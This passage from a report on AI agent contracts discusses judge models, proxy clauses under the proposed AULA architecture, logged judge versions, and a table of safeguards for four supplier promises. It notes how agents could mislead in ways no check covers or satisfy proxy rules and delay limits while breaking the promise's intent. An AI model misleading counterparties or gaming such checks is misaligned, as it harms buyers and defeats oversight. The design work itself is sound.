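An engineer can find both errors by reading a few lines, which is the main advantage over a single large judge. The buyer can test each question separately, and a dispute about "misleading" becomes one about, say, whether the agent had already corrected the buyer. But Mazza and Levi acknowledge that correctness depends on how the stronger model reads the policy, and that verifying such programs is still an open problem. The buyer and supplier should therefore label the test cases themselves, or at least review the model's labels.

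### Naming the judge in the agreement

The contract should also say who answers the questions that remain and how much the answers count. Blycha and colleagues propose this as part of the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). An AULA contract can pair a clause in ordinary language with a clause that a program enforces, and the second does not have to restate the first. In their example, an agent must act "as a good agent" when buying cinema tickets. The paired rule requires it to call home for instructions five times a day and to buy nothing if nobody answers. An agent could obey this rule and still not be a good agent, so the rule is a proxy commitment.

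The parties can also name an evaluator for the clause written in ordinary language. This evaluator may be a person, a specified model or a combination. Its opinion only informs the decision unless the parties give it more weight. They can also leave a clause entirely to a later review of the records. As in Sapien, a learned component can refuse an action, require further approval or refer the matter to a responsible person, but it cannot turn a refusal into an approval.

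When the programmed clause and the written promise disagree, the clause governs while the agent is running. In a later dispute, the ordinary language prevails unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A supplier that deliberately holds goods for 47 hours would therefore satisfy the two-day rule but could still lose the case. The system also records which version of the judge model produced each opinion and a fingerprint of its input, so the supplier could not quietly replace a strict model with a lenient one.

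AULA is a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among its open questions. Naming an evaluator doesn't make it accurate or neutral. If the responsible person works for the supplier, the buyer must again rely on the supplier's word. For the promise not to mislead, the parties might name a frozen judge model that can block messages and an outside arbitrator who settles disputes, so that neither side controls the final decision.

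### Designs for the supplier's four promises

The designs can be combined, and only the price cap needs none of them. The table gives a plausible choice for each promise.

| Promise | Design | What the buyer still has to trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quote above 100 | A fixed rule on every quote, with fees included in the price | The filter, and that every quote passes through it | The supplier asks for something other than money |
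| Buyer's stock stays at 50 or more | A filter that ships in time, and a deposit that pays out on an independent daily count | The count, the demand estimate and the filter's access to the warehouse | The line stops, and the deposit covers only part of the loss |
| No misleading about capacity | The true figure on every message, and a judge model that answers narrow questions and can only block | The source of the figure, the judge model and the arbitrator | A message misleads in a way that no question covers |
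| No delay to extract a higher price | No express fee on postponed orders, a two-day limit that triggers an inspection, and the original promise for disputes | The carrier's scans, the supplier's maintenance records and the inspector | The supplier delays within the limit or asks for a different concession |
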